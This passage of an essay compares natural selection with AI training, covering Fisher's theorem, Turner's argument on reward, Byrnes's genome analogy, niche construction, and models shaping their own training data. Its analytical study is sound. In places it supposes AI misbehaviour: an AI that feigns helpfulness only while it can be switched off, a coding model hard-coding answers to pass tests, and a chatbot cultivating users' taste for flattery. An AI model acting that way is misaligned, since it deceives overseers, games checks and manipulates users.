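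A made-up example shows how this fits with Fisher's theorem. Suppose half the plants are trees, which leave 1.1 offspring each, and half are bushes, which leave 0.9, so the average is 1. In the next generation 55 percent are trees, and if nothing else changed the average would rise to 1.01, which is the increase given by the theorem. But if the additional shade reduces each plant's offspring by 0.05, the average falls to 0.96, even though trees still leave more offspring than bushes and keep spreading.

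Fisher knew this. He counted the shade as "deterioration of the environment", which his theorem leaves out. Other biologists long read the theorem as a claim about the total change in fitness, and many then rejected it when simple models showed that average fitness can decline. George Price later established that the theorem is correct about the part it covers, though he was disappointed that it didn't cover more. Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, draws attention to a neglected equation that Fisher published ten pages after the theorem:

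dM/dt = W − D − M/C.

Here M is average fitness, measured as birth rate minus death rate. W is the genetic variance in fitness, D is the deterioration of the environment, and C is a constant that governs the effect of crowding. Fisher needed the negative terms because average growth must be about zero most of the time, as *Defining fitness in an uncertain world* points out. A population that grew by 1 percent a generation would multiply by about 10^43 in 10,000 generations. *Host–parasite coevolution* quotes Fisher's view that "evolutionary changes in progress in associated organisms" probably worsen the environment more than changes in climate do.

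Grafen also calculates that when the best value of a trait moves at a steady rate λ, the population settles at a constant distance λτ/μ behind it. A larger τ means weaker selection, and a larger μ means more new variation from mutation.

Sometimes selection goes in a circle. Some bacteria make both a toxin that kills their rivals and its antidote. Once every survivor has the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy, so bacteria that have stopped making it take over. The antidote is then wasteful too, and disappears. This leaves a population with no defence, in which a bacterium with both the toxin and the antidote would do very well.

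So "evolution optimised humans for inclusive fitness" is true only in a restricted sense. Gardner shows that Fisher's theorem also holds for inclusive fitness, so selection has a consistent direction at each moment, but it need not make a population better off or larger. This is a problem for *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, which calls humans a success by evolution's measure because human intelligence increased that measure so much. A large population is some evidence of success, but selection can also shrink a population, as in the example of the trees.

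### Do organisms behave as if they maximise fitness?

The idea that selection maximises fitness "gets a bad press in population genetics", according to *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, but it remains widespread elsewhere in biology. Birch (2017), in *Fitness Maximization*, distinguishes four varieties of the idea and argues that none entails any other. Birch also quotes textbooks that state the idea as an assumption, including one from 1992 on how organisms divide their lives between growth and reproduction.

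Gardner defends the assumption as a research method. Biologists work out what an animal would do if it were perfectly suited to its circumstances, and compare this with what it does. A large mismatch usually means that they have misunderstood something about the animal, so they correct the model and try again. The method doesn't require animals to be perfect. Birch accepts it but doubts the stronger claim that selection reliably produces near-optimal organisms. In *The inclusive fitness controversy*, he points out that steady improvement depends on conditions such as a stable environment and a favourable genetic basis for the trait.

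Okasha reaches a similar conclusion in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). According to Wilson's review, he finds no theoretical justification for the general claim that selection maximises fitness, so biologists have to make the case from evidence about particular traits. Okasha thinks it is often reasonable to treat an organism as if it had a goal, as when a biologist describes a cactus as using spines to protect itself. Treating natural selection itself as an agent with a goal more often leads to confusion. Popular statements of the evolution analogy treat it this way when they describe what evolution "wanted". But the argument can be made without such language, by comparing two criteria of selection.

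Even an organism can fail to look like an agent with one goal. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the example of an ant infected by a liver fluke. By day the ant forages normally, which serves its own reproduction. But every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, which helps the fluke reproduce because a sheep may eat the ant. Okasha argues that most organisms have evolved ways to suppress such conflicts, so describing an organism as having a single goal is usually a good approximation.

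Biologists still argue about inclusive fitness. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, accept that nobody has shown that organisms maximise it in a fully general model, but think social biology would be more or less impossible without it. In *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness*, Levin and Grafen (2021) found that organisms do maximise inclusive fitness in some of the models that had seemed to show otherwise, if Hamilton's definition is reinterpreted.

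Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions proposed replacing inclusive fitness with "folk inclusive fitness", which also credits individuals with the effects of help they receive. They imagined a species that breeds in pairs, in which one member can raise two offspring only if the other helps. On their reading, inclusive fitness leaves out any offspring that an individual owes to help, so the breeder scores 0 and the helper scores 2r, two offspring multiplied by relatedness. This implies, absurdly, that every individual should want to be the helper. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, reply that this misreads Hamilton, whose definition removes only the social effects that differ from the population's average. But even they call the idea that organisms act *as if* maximising fitness an approximation.

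The "as if" matters for the analogy with AI because an organism may be well designed for one result while responding to something else. Okasha discusses plankton that move up and down in the water each day, which keeps the light around them roughly constant. They respond mainly to light, but the behaviour probably evolved because of a benefit that goes along with light, such as avoiding predators. They will follow an artificial lamp whether or not it makes them safer. This is much like the maze system that headed for red things, and it supports the weak version of the analogy even if nobody proves a general theorem about fitness.

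### Is fitness a target or a measurement?

Biologists use "fitness" in two ways, as *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* explains. It can mean a measurable quantity that accounts for which traits spread, or a goal that all of an organism's traits serve. Some critics of the analogy between evolution and AI training think it confuses these two meanings.

Their case rests on the moth breeder, who wanted pale moths. The fitnesses of 45 and 32.5 measure how strongly the breeder favoured the light variant, and it would be strange to say that the breeder was optimising the moths for fitness. If the breeder had preferred dark moths, the dark variant would have had the higher fitness. Whatever a process selects has the highest fitness by definition, so saying that selection favours the fittest doesn't identify the trait it favours. The same reasoning applies when birds do the selecting. When soot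 blackened English cities, dark peppered moths were harder for birds to see and became common, and when the air cleared the pale ones came back. On this view, selection favoured darkness and then paleness, and had no constant target.

If that is right, we should ask whether humans still pursue the particular things that selection favoured, and mostly they do. Selection favoured people who cared for their children, for example, and most parents still work hard to care for theirs. A developer who trains a network to classify pictures also keeps the same criterion throughout, whereas the criteria in natural selection changed. The critics therefore expect AI systems to stay closer to what their training selected than humans have to what evolution selected.

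The argument seems weakest where it moves from the breeder to the birds. The breeder's choice of colour determines the moths' chances of reproducing, whereas in the wild the favoured colour results from how soot and birds affect survival. The fact that moths live longer when birds can't see them explains both changes of direction. It also predicts what would happen if the trees turned green, which a list of the colours selected so far does not.

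Selection on fur length can be described in the same two ways. When animals move from a cold region to a warm one, selection stops favouring long fur and starts favouring short fur. But it has favoured the rule "long fur if it is cold, short fur if it is warm" all along, and some animals do follow such a rule. Enough rules of this kind would completely describe how to maximise inclusive fitness. No animal could follow them all, because inherited instructions that go unused decay over the generations. A dragonfly that instead worked out the best response to each situation itself would need a much larger brain than it could get enough food to support.

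This suggests a less optimistic conclusion than the critics'. Selecting for inclusive fitness amounted to selecting for a bundle of simpler traits that matched it in the ancestral environment, and selection alone could not have separated the two. Likewise, training an AI system on human values would favour the simplest way to match those values on the training data.

Defenders also compare evolution with AlphaGo, the Go program that improved partly by playing against versions of itself. A trick may win games early in training and stop winning once opponents learn to answer it, but the objective is still to win. Critics reply that the bacteria are different, because selection first favours making the toxin and then favours not making it, as if AlphaGo were rewarded for winning and later for losing. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the same Go move can be excellent against one opponent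 and terrible against another while the aim of the game stays the same.

The defenders' point about smallpox, that old motives can produce behaviour that selection never acted on, holds whether selection had one target, many or none. Suppose an AI system wants something of no value to people, and has always helped them because they would otherwise switch it off. If people lost the ability to switch it off, its behaviour could become dangerous without any change in its goal.

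The weak version of the analogy therefore survives. The strong version is harder to defend, because the size of the human departure depends on which standard we choose, and defenders have sometimes stated theirs carelessly. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects to the claim that people care about passing on their traits but not their genes. "Gene" can mean a stretch of DNA or a unit of heredity, and only the second meaning matters here. An animal could easily make a few spare copies of its genome in every cell, but this would not make it fitter. Fitness consists of passing on heritable traits to new individuals, and many people do want that. A commenter on the essay replied that people still have far fewer babies than they could, though far more than they would by chance, and that whether to call this misalignment is a matter of interpretation.

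### What a written objective changes

AI training has an objective in a more literal sense. For a language model it is usually a loss such as −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct next word. The loss is about 0.69 when p is 0.5 and about 0.11 when p is 0.9. A programmer can print this number at any point in training, and the formula usually stays the same throughout. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* finds it absurd to deny that people can train for X and get X, given how often engineers train networks for very specific tasks.

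A network can perform a task without having a high score as its goal, as Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay about reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and receives a numerical reward. Turner calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward.

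The mathematics gives no general reason to expect this. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods, each update has the form

change in weights = α × R × ∇ log π(a|s).

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the network gives to action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in weight space that raises that probability fastest. R is the reward that followed, and α is a small constant. The reward determines how big the step is and whether it makes the action more or less likely. The formula doesn't require the network to represent R.

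Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to notice the rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. Later the robot learns how the button works. Turner sees no reason why it should then want to press the button, and thinks it has a good reason not to, because pressing it would gradually turn the robot into one that cared about the button and no longer picked up rubbish.

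Turner argues that we can't conclude that training will produce systems that want high reward just because it selects for high reward. He uses the weak version of the evolution analogy to show that this kind of inference is invalid. He adds that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it, as redness did in the maze.

A gap between the training objective and the learned goal is therefore not necessarily a failure. The trainer wanted a clean floor, so a robot that cares about rubbish and is indifferent to its reward is what the trainer hoped for, even though by the standard of its training objective it is as "misaligned" as humans are with inclusive fitness. It seems to be a mistake to count every such gap as bad, as in the strong version of the analogy. But a robot that had learned to care about something else that went along with reward would be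 equally indifferent to reward, so Turner's argument doesn't show that the robot will learn the goal the trainer wanted.

*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a target state, which guides action, from a success metric, which an outside process uses to evaluate the action afterwards. Fitness and reward are both success metrics. Whether either also becomes a target state depends on how the system works.

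Some AI systems do pursue reward. In value iteration, an older method, a table holds an estimate of the value of every state, and repeated updates carry high values back from distant states to nearer ones. Turner observes that such a method would eventually send an agent across the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug. That outcome is guaranteed only under conditions like trying every action, which would quickly destroy a real machine. In 2023 he added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly without planning through a model of the world. The writer Gwern disagrees with him and, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, argues that reward *is* the target for a broad range of algorithms. A system that predicts the reward of each plan and carries out the best one does seem to pursue reward in an ordinary sense.

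Language models raise a further difficulty, which Turner said he had not yet analysed. They are trained on a lot of text about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so they may already have thoughts about reward that it can reinforce. A coding model that writes the expected answers into its program to pass a test might want reward, or it might have learned that passing tests is the task, but people often take this behaviour as proof that it wants reward.

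### The genome and the brain

Many critics think evolution is a poor analogy for gradient descent because natural selection shaped the brain only through the genome, and each brain then learned for decades. Steven Byrnes proposes a different comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*.

| Part of AI development | Counterpart in the evolution analogy | Counterpart in Byrnes's analogy |
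|---|---|---|
| Engineers who write the code | Usually none | Natural selection |
| The code for training and running the system | Usually none | The human genome |
| Training | Natural selection | Learning within a lifetime |
| The trained system | The human brain | How an adult thinks and acts |

Byrnes expects people to design the learning algorithm of a human-level AI themselves, much as engineers building flapping-wing aircraft studied birds and aerodynamics rather than breeding thousands of generations of machines. He thinks automated search is best for programs that are complicated but take little compute to run, such as image classifiers, whereas learning algorithms are fairly simple in principle but take a great deal of compute to run. He also notes that people go on learning as they think, while the evolution analogy assumes that the finished product works without the process that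 made it.

Language models fit each column only partly. People designed the method that trains them, as Byrnes expected. But gradient descent found the procedures inside the network, and nobody fully understands those procedures. A model can also learn a new task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. In these respects, the older analogy has held up better than he predicted.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* most sharply states the objection that evolution produces a general plan for an organism, while a training run produces an actual AI. It may be impossible to write a genome that makes every adult want one highly abstract thing, however it grows up. If so, evolution's failure would suggest that developers can't instil a goal just by choosing a network's size and learning rate, but nobody is trying to instil one that way.

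Evolution could hardly have made humans value inclusive fitness, also because selection needs variation. No ancestral human had the concept, so none could have valued it more than the others did, and selection had no such difference to favour. Hubinger and colleagues made a related point in 2019. Early humans could see food and feel pain, but they perceived nothing that gave them information about DNA, so their genes would have had to supply the whole idea. A language model learns from text in which people discuss at length what they want, so it probably has some concept of its developers' intentions before anyone begins to reward it for acting on them. This removes an obstacle that was decisive in the human case, which weakens the strong version, but it doesn't follow that training will attach the system's motives to the right concept.

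Critics who prefer the comparison with learning in a single lifetime point out that it also offers far more evidence, because there are billions of people to observe but only one human species. People don't simply pursue whatever activates the brain's reward circuits. Most would refuse to press a button that stimulated those circuits to the maximum but killed a member of their family. So the weak version holds here too. But what people value is closely related to what they have found rewarding. For example, someone who grew up happily with dogs is unlikely to use great power to rid the world of them.

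Evolution still matters here because it built the human reward circuits. A snake with human intelligence, raised in a human family and sent to school, would probably not end up with human values, because its brain would reward different things. In AI training, developers design the rewards. They can at least test the result, and *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that such tests should now count for much more than any analogy. Similarly, the fact that most wars kill fewer than a million people is a reasonable starting point for forecasting the next war, but nobody would use it to estimate the casualties of a war already under way, when there is direct evidence to use.

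## How do organisms change the selection that acts on them?

Organisms can alter the selection on themselves or their descendants by changing their surroundings, a process called niche construction. Beavers have adapted to ponds that beavers made, and people have spent thousands of years adapting to their own farms, herds and villages. Few species evolve in a fixed environment, but the evolution analogy treats the ancestral environment as fixed until modern technology disturbed it. Biologists agree that niche construction happens, but not on how much it matters.

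### Lewontin's equations

Richard Lewontin, one of the two authors of the bookkeeping objection to the gene-centred view, wrote the idea as a pair of equations in 1983. He began with what he took to be the usual picture:

dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(E).

O is the state of the organisms, E is the state of their environment, and each equation gives a rate of change. According to the first equation, how organisms evolve depends on what they are already like and on their surroundings. According to the second, the environment changes for reasons of its own, as it does when an ice age begins. Lewontin thought the second equation was wrong and replaced it with

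dE/dt = g(O, E).

Organisms also affect their environment. If beavers become better at building dams, their ponds may get deeper, and deeper ponds may favour better swimmers. Uller and Helanterä (2017) explain in *Niche Construction and Conceptual Change in Evolutionary Biology* that a species can therefore come to fit its surroundings either because selection changes the organisms or because the organisms change the environment to suit themselves.

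In *Deconstructing niche construction*, a published conversation with Burghardt, Kevin Laland says that Lewontin made his case in words and left others to work out what experiments or models should follow. The Oxford biologist John Odling-Smee took up this work. He coined the term "niche construction" in 1988, and he, Laland and Marcus Feldman then set out a research programme in *Niche Construction* (1996).

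Every organism changes its surroundings a little, if only by breathing, so biologists need a way to pick out the changes that matter. Laland, Matthews and Feldman (2016), in *An introduction to niche construction theory*, give three conditions:

1. The organism significantly modifies its environment.
2. The modification alters the selection on some population, which may belong to another species.
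3. That population evolves in response.

The first two conditions are enough for niche construction, but it affects evolution only if the third holds too. The third is by far the hardest to establish. Laland, Matthews and Feldman admit that for many nests and burrows, nobody has yet shown that building them affected the evolution of the builder or any other species. But they list some cases with good evidence, including microbes in laboratory experiments and plants that have evolved to burn easily.

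In his work on the extended phenotype, Dawkins asked how a dam affects the spread of the gene variants that lead beavers to build dams. Niche construction theorists also ask how the dam, which can outlast the beavers that built it, affects selection on beavers' other traits, from social behaviour to vulnerability to disease.

### Ecological inheritance

Some constructed surroundings last only as long as their maker. A spider's web has probably changed the selection on spiders, since some species now put dummy spiders in their webs, which draw birds' attention away from the real one. But each spider builds its own web and leaves its young only genes. A cuckoo also leaves her chick surroundings she has chosen, by laying her egg in another bird's nest. Cuckoos seem to have adapted to these surroundings, since their eggs hatch quickly and the chicks push the host's eggs out of the nest. Earthworms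 live in soil that many generations of worms have already burrowed through and enriched.

The chosen nest and the worked soil are examples of ecological inheritance, the changed surroundings that one generation leaves to the next. Unlike genes, these surroundings may come from an entire earlier population, not just from an individual's parents.

Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman studied the consequences with a model of two genes. One gene affects how much an organism modifies some resource, such as topsoil. The other affects a trait whose usefulness depends on that resource, such as how much mucus a worm secretes. Let x be the share of the population's gene copies, at the first gene, that are the constructing variant. In the simplest version, the amount of the resource, R, is the average of x over the last n generations:

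R = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n.

The second gene has two variants, A and a. The part of fitness that depends on the resource is proportional to R for individuals with two copies of A, to 1 − R for those with two copies of a, and to √(R(1 − R)) for those with one of each. These three quantities are equal when R is 0.5. Selection favours A when R is above 0.5 and favours a when R is below it. When R is 0.9, for example, the quantities are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3.

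As an invented example, suppose n is 10, and x rises from zero by a tenth each generation until every worm is a constructor. By generation 6, most of the copies are the constructing variant, but R is still only 0.21 because it includes the earlier generations, when few worms were constructing. R doesn't pass one-half until generation 10. During this time lag, selection still favours a, even though most worms are making an environment that suits A.

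Suppose that, much later, all the worms stop constructing at once. R falls by 0.1 each generation but stays above one-half for four more generations, so selection keeps favouring A even though no worm is constructing. *Niche Construction* calls this evolutionary "momentum". In real soil, both effects could last far longer than in this example.

During the lag, selection favours the a variant, so A becomes rarer, and a small population may lose it altogether before the new conditions arrive. Niche construction can also spread variants that would otherwise be harmful, according to the abstract of *The evolutionary consequences of niche construction*, the paper that reports the model.

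Resources often change for other reasons as well, and Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman (2001), in *Cultural niche construction and human evolution*, use a more realistic equation:

Rₜ = k₁Rₜ₋₁(1 − cxₜ) + k₂xₜ + k₃.

Here k₁ is the share of the resource that lasts from one generation to the next, k₂ is what the constructors add, k₃ is what arrives without them, and c is how far they use the resource up. One of the plotted cases has k₁ = 0.5, k₂ = 0.4, k₃ = 0.1 and c = 0. In that case, R settles at 0.2 without constructors and at 1 if everyone is a constructor. It reaches one-half when 37.5 percent of the population are constructors, so a minority can reverse the direction of selection on everyone.

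In the 2001 model, the constructing trait is something people learn from their parents, such as a farming practice. Learned practices can spread much faster than gene variants, so the time lags are usually shorter. A practice can also spread or disappear against natural selection. In one case, people who follow a practice have a fitness of 1.1, compared with 0.9 for everyone else, but the practice still dies out because only a quarter of the children of mixed couples take it up.

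### Cancelling a change and creating one

Earthworms live on land but still have kidneys suited to fresh water. They manage because their burrowing makes it easier to take up water from the soil. Most animals that moved from water to land evolved different bodies in response to the drier conditions. Earthworms largely offset the dryness by changing the soil, so there was less selection for a different kidney. Odling-Smee and his colleagues call this counteractive niche construction.

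Inceptive niche construction creates new conditions instead of restoring those an organism's ancestors lived in. For example, British tits learned to peck through the foil tops of milk bottles and drink the milk, which no earlier tit had been able to do. This behaviour may now be selecting for some further change in tits, although according to *Niche Construction* the evolutionary consequences are unknown.

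Laland predicts that selection will be weaker and steadier where organisms buffer themselves against outside changes, but unusually strong, at least initially, where they have just created something new.

### Selection in the wild

The best test of the first prediction is a meta-analysis by Clark, Deffner and colleagues (2020), *Niche Construction Affects the Variability and Strength of Natural Selection*, which collected 1,230 selection gradients from 34 studies of 31 wild species. A selection gradient measures how strongly fitness depends on one trait, after allowing for the effects of related traits. For example, a gradient of 0.2 for leg length means birds whose legs are one standard deviation longer than average have about 20 percent higher fitness than average.

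Clark and Deffner classified each gradient by whether the selection came mainly from something that organisms had built or chosen, such as a nest, from something they hardly affected, such as the weather, or from a mixture. They worked separately, without seeing the gradients, and nearly always agreed. Their agreement scores were 0.91 for comparisons between years and 0.95 for comparisons between places, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

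Selection varied less from year to year when it came at least partly from constructed features. The 99 percent credible intervals, the ranges that very probably contain the true values, did not overlap for the two groups. The result was similar whether the team counted only physical structures or only choices of habitat and food, and whether or not the species under selection had done the constructing. The difference also remained clear in 98.3 percent of 1,000 runs in which the team deliberately misclassified a random tenth of the data.

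Other results were less clear. Selection from sources that organisms had constructed also seemed to vary less from place to place, but it varied more in the studies that had measured selection from both constructed and other sources. Average selection from constructed sources was also somewhat weaker.

Clark and colleagues call their analysis "provisional rather than definitive", which seems right. The comparison between years included only 48 gradients from purely constructed sources, from three species. In the group that gave the clear result, 443 of the 491 gradients were mixed cases. Laland, Odling-Smee and John Endler, who had published the predictions in 2017, also co-wrote the paper that tested them, although the two people who did the classifying had not published on the topic before.

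The analysis also could not test the prediction that selection is unusually strong under newly created conditions, because only eight gradients fell into that category. This is the prediction most directly relevant to people who transform their surroundings in a few generations.

Better data may come from species that create their own comparison groups. *Habitat Differences in Resource Density and Distribution Affect Ecology and Life History* (2025) is about a small cichlid fish that lives in empty shells on the floor of Lake Tanganyika. In some areas the fish's activity gathers the shells into clusters, while in neighbouring areas the shells form a continuous bed. Biologists can compare fish in the two settings without building anything, though the areas may differ in other ways too.

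### Taking the construction away

Experimenters can also test the effects of niche construction by preventing it, as Schwab, Casasa and Moczek (2017) did with *Onthophagus* beetles in *Evidence of developmental niche construction in dung beetles*. The mother buries a ball of dung and lays a single egg in it. The ball is the larva's only food until adulthood. The larva eats the dung, excretes into the ball and eats the mixture. It also moves the contents around, repairs weak places in the wall and builds a chamber to pupate in.

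Larvae that couldn't rework their ball developed more slowly, became smaller adults and reproduced less, according to the summary in *Vertically inherited microbiota and environment‐modifying behaviors*, a later study of a related beetle. A review, *On the Reciprocally Causal and Constructive Nature of Developmental Plasticity and Robustness*, adds that males and females normally differ in the tibia, a section of the leg, but this difference shrank greatly or disappeared in every species tested when larvae couldn't rework their ball. The sex difference therefore depended partly on what the larvae did to their surroundings.

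*Environmental modifications of dung beetle larvae shape their growth and life history*, from 2025, tested whether larvae modify dung in ways that suit their own species by moving newly hatched larvae into artificial balls. Larvae of the same species had already worked on some of the balls, larvae of a related species had worked on others, and the rest were untouched. If the modifications suit the species that makes them, the larvae should have done best in balls modified by their own species. Instead, the study reports "complex and unexpected relationships" between the modifications and how the larvae developed. The original finding that beetles do worse when they can't rework their dung still stands, but the reason is now less clear.

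*Why developmental niche construction is not selective niche construction* separates construction that affects how an individual grows from construction that affects which variants do best in a population. The beetle experiments are good evidence of the first kind, but they don't show that generations of larvae reworking dung have changed which gene variants spread among beetles, which the third condition requires.

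### Milk and malaria

Dairying is the textbook example of niche construction that has changed human genes. Milk contains a sugar called lactose, which infants digest with an enzyme called lactase. Most mammals, including most people, stop making much lactase after weaning. But some people have gene variants that let them keep making it throughout life, a condition called lactase persistence. It is common in populations that have long kept milk animals, such as those of northern Europe. The usual explanation is that once people began to keep cattle, sheep and goats for milk, adults who could digest lactose got more food from the herd and left more children.

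Laland, Matthews and Feldman call the evolution of lactase genes among herders the best-researched example of human culture altering selection on human genes. Even the critics accept this example. *Niche construction*, a 2017 post on Jerry Coyne's blog Why Evolution Is True, acknowledges that it can be seen as niche construction.

If the usual explanation is complete, selection for lactase persistence should have been stronger when and where people used more milk. Richard Evershed and colleagues tested this in 2022 in *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe*. They mapped milk use over the last 9,000 years from about 7,000 traces of fat in ancient pottery, and compared milk use with the frequency of the main European variant in ancient DNA. People used milk widely from the arrival of farming, but the variant remained rare for thousands of years. A model in which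 selection rose and fell with milk use explained the variant's history no better than one with constant selection.

Evershed and colleagues also looked at about 500,000 living people in the UK Biobank, a health database. The variant was only weakly associated with drinking milk and was not consistently associated with better health or more children. Many adults without it evidently drink milk with little harm.

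"Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe" suggests that undigested lactose did its harm during famine and disease. It can cause diarrhoea, which is usually just unpleasant but can kill someone who is starving or already has an infection. Proxies for famine and disease, such as population swings and settlement density, explained the history of the lactase persistence variant better than milk use did.

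This complicates the example, but dairying was still necessary, because the variant would have had no benefit without milk in the diet. Dairying seems to have made selection possible, while other factors determined how strong it was. People were partly responsible for some of those factors too, because they built the dense settlements where disease spread.

Malaria involves an even longer chain of causes. In West Africa, Kwa-speaking farmers traditionally cleared rainforest to grow yams. Rain collected in the clearings, mosquitoes bred in the standing water, and malaria became more common. This strengthened selection for the sickle variant. In the earlier example, where people with two ordinary copies had a fitness of 0.9, the variant settled at 11 percent. If more malaria lowered that fitness to 0.8, the variant would settle at 20 percent.

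*Cultural niche construction and human evolution* points out that the number of yam farmers would be a poor guide to how common the variant is. The amount of standing water matters more, and it depends on rainfall as well as farming. The same could be said of milk. We can know that a practice has changed selection on a population without knowing how strongly or when.

### Is it a separate cause of evolution?

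In their 2003 book, Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman claimed that niche construction "requires a reformulation of evolutionary theory" (quoted in Manning and Godfray's 2004 review, *Niche Markets*). Critics have objected to the concept's breadth and disputed whether it is new and whether it describes a process.

Dawkins thought the term "niche construction" covered too much. In 2004 he proposed to keep it for things that selection has shaped for their effect on the environment, such as a beaver's dam, and to call mere side effects "niche changing". Advocates answer that side effects can have large consequences too. For example, some snails in the Negev desert eat lichens that grow inside rocks, which makes soil that supports other desert life, and seabird droppings turn the shrubland on some islands into grassland.

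Dawkins's distinction still seems worth keeping. If selection has shaped how beavers build, we have reason to expect dams to be generally good for beavers. We have no such reason to expect a side effect to be good for the animal that causes it, so it is misleading to call both "niche construction" and then say that niche construction tends to suit the constructor.

Selection may not favour even deliberate-looking improvements to the environment, because others can benefit from them without contributing. Scheiner and colleagues (2022) used simulations to study when selection favours altering a habitat if many members of the same species share the benefit. They suggest that their results may limit claims that niche construction is generally adaptive, and expect selection for such alterations to be even weaker when other species also benefit.

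Other critics think ordinary theory already covers all this. Coyne writes on his blog that biologists can model niche construction as a "simple two-gene situation", in which evolution at one gene alters selection on the other, possibly with a time lag. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* notes that the earliest mathematical models of natural selection, by Fisher and Haldane, already included organisms' effects on their own selection. The trees in the previous section that shaded one another are an example of such an effect. In 2017 Manan Gupta and colleagues made the complaint at length in a paper subtitled "the construction of an academic niche?"

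Feldman, Odling-Smee and Laland replied that Gupta's criticisms were off target. In his conversation with Burghardt, Laland says that the theory has never included the claim that biologists neglect the topic. This seems inconsistent with the subtitle of the 2003 book, *The Neglected Process in Evolution*. But he could fairly say that biologists had studied many examples without treating them as one process.

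In *The Niche Construction Perspective*, from 2014, Laland and four sceptics, led by Thomas Scott-Phillips, tried to identify where they differed. All five agreed that nobody strictly needs niche construction theory to study the natural world or make predictions about it. Laland replied that what matters is whether biologists using the conventional approach actually arrive at the same insights, since a framework affects what people look for. This claim is much weaker than the one in the 2003 book. Uller and Helanterä also point out, awkwardly for advocates, that ecologists who study feedback between populations and resources use similar paired equations and mostly see no need for a new theory.

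Sceptics doubted that niche construction is an evolutionary process because they counted only what changes gene frequencies directly, whereas advocates count anything that consistently biases the direction or speed of evolution. Uller and Helanterä trace this disagreement to an assumption about whether the causes of variation, fitness differences and inheritance work independently of each other. If they do, we can credit selection with the fit between beavers and ponds, because selection also produced the beavers' ability to build dams. If they don't, an explanation has to follow how beavers and dams affect each other in turn, and crediting only one step is arbitrary.

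Both sides seem partly right: existing mathematics can handle niche construction, as the sceptics argue, but people who use that mathematics often leave niche construction out, as the advocates complain. Little else depends on whether niche construction is called a "process". According to *Through Time and Across Traits*, a 2026 paper on human evolution, both sides accept that when a species alters its environment, the selection acting on it depends partly on its past behaviour.

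### Motives in a rebuilt world

A new way of farming or building can spread in one lifetime, but gene frequencies change much more slowly. If each copy of a gene variant gives a 5 percent advantage, the variant takes about 94 generations to go from 1 percent of the population to 50 percent, or more than 2,000 years in humans. So when people rebuild their environment, they act on motives that selection has hardly begun to adjust.

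In Lewontin's terms, the organism (O) stays nearly constant while the environment (E) changes quickly. But in his second equation the change in E still depends on O, which makes it unlike a change in the climate. People who dislike being cold build shelters and make clothes, and people who like sweet food plant orchards and refine sugar. The new environment therefore tends to contain more of what its builders already wanted.

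Construction keeps an evolved motive aligned with reproduction when the thing people want still comes with the benefit that made wanting it useful. Warmth mostly does, since a baby is safer from the cold in a heated house than in a cave. Sweetness often doesn't, as the sucralose example showed. Because people build to get what they want, not the benefit it once brought, construction can either preserve the link between a motive and its benefit or break it faster than other causes would.

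Laland and Brown (2006) emphasise the protection that niche construction provides. They argue that modern humans are not unusually mismatched with their environment, because people build a world "largely to suit themselves", and natural selection acts rapidly where they fail to do so. This is a useful correction to the view that people have Stone Age minds unsuited to modern cities. But "suit themselves" can mean that people are comfortable or that they leave more descendants, and the argument depends on the second meaning. Modern birth rates are an obvious reason to doubt that greater comfort always means more descendants.

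Selection may also act on something other than the motive. Clark and colleagues suspect that human construction often shifts selection from one trait to another rather than removing it, since people have been under strong selection recently despite their control over their surroundings. Milk fits this suggestion. Early herders presumably drank it out of hunger, just as their ancestors ate other foods. Their way of life created a new problem, and the resulting evolution changed how long the gut makes the enzyme that digests lactose but, as far as anyone knows, didn't change their hunger.

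## Do AI systems shape the data and feedback that train them?

Early herders changed the selection on their own genes by keeping cattle. The counterpart in AI would be a model whose behaviour changes the data or feedback that later adjusts its weights. Only some kinds of training allow this. In those, a model may fit its data better and better while both the model and the data move away from what the developer wanted.

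*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies distribution shift caused by a system's own behaviour. If a crash predictor trained on summer data is used on snowy roads, its data shift because of the weather. But if a collision alarm prevents crashes by prompting drivers to brake, the alarm itself changes the data, and that change is desirable.

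The three conditions for evolution by niche construction apply fairly directly to AI training. A model has to change its surroundings, the change has to alter which behaviour training favours, and training then has to change the model. AI researchers rarely describe training in these terms. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) is an exception. It describes the effect of language models on their own future training text as a niche-construction problem, but does not model the feedback. Applying the three conditions to particular training methods therefore relies on inference from the biology.

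### Fixed data, chosen data and changed users

When gradient descent trains a network on a fixed collection of text, nothing the network predicts affects the text. If it gives "Paris" too low a probability, its weights change, but the next sentence in the collection is the same as it would have been anyway. Niche construction has no counterpart here within a single training run. (Text written by one model can enter the training data of later ones, which is a matter of inheritance between models.)

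In reinforcement learning, a model's actions help determine what it sees next. Suppose a system in a maze usually turns left at the first junction. It then collects most of its experience in the left half, so training rarely corrects mistakes it would make in the right half. This resembles an animal choosing where to live, except that the maze usually resets after each attempt, so any changes the system makes to it don't last.

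Changes in users persist from one conversation to the next. If a chatbot makes people more fond of flattery, that taste will affect how they rate later responses, and those ratings may train the next version. That version would then learn from people whom the previous version had changed, which is the closest parallel to ecological inheritance.

| Kind of training | What determines the next training example | Closest biological counterpart |
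|---|---|---|
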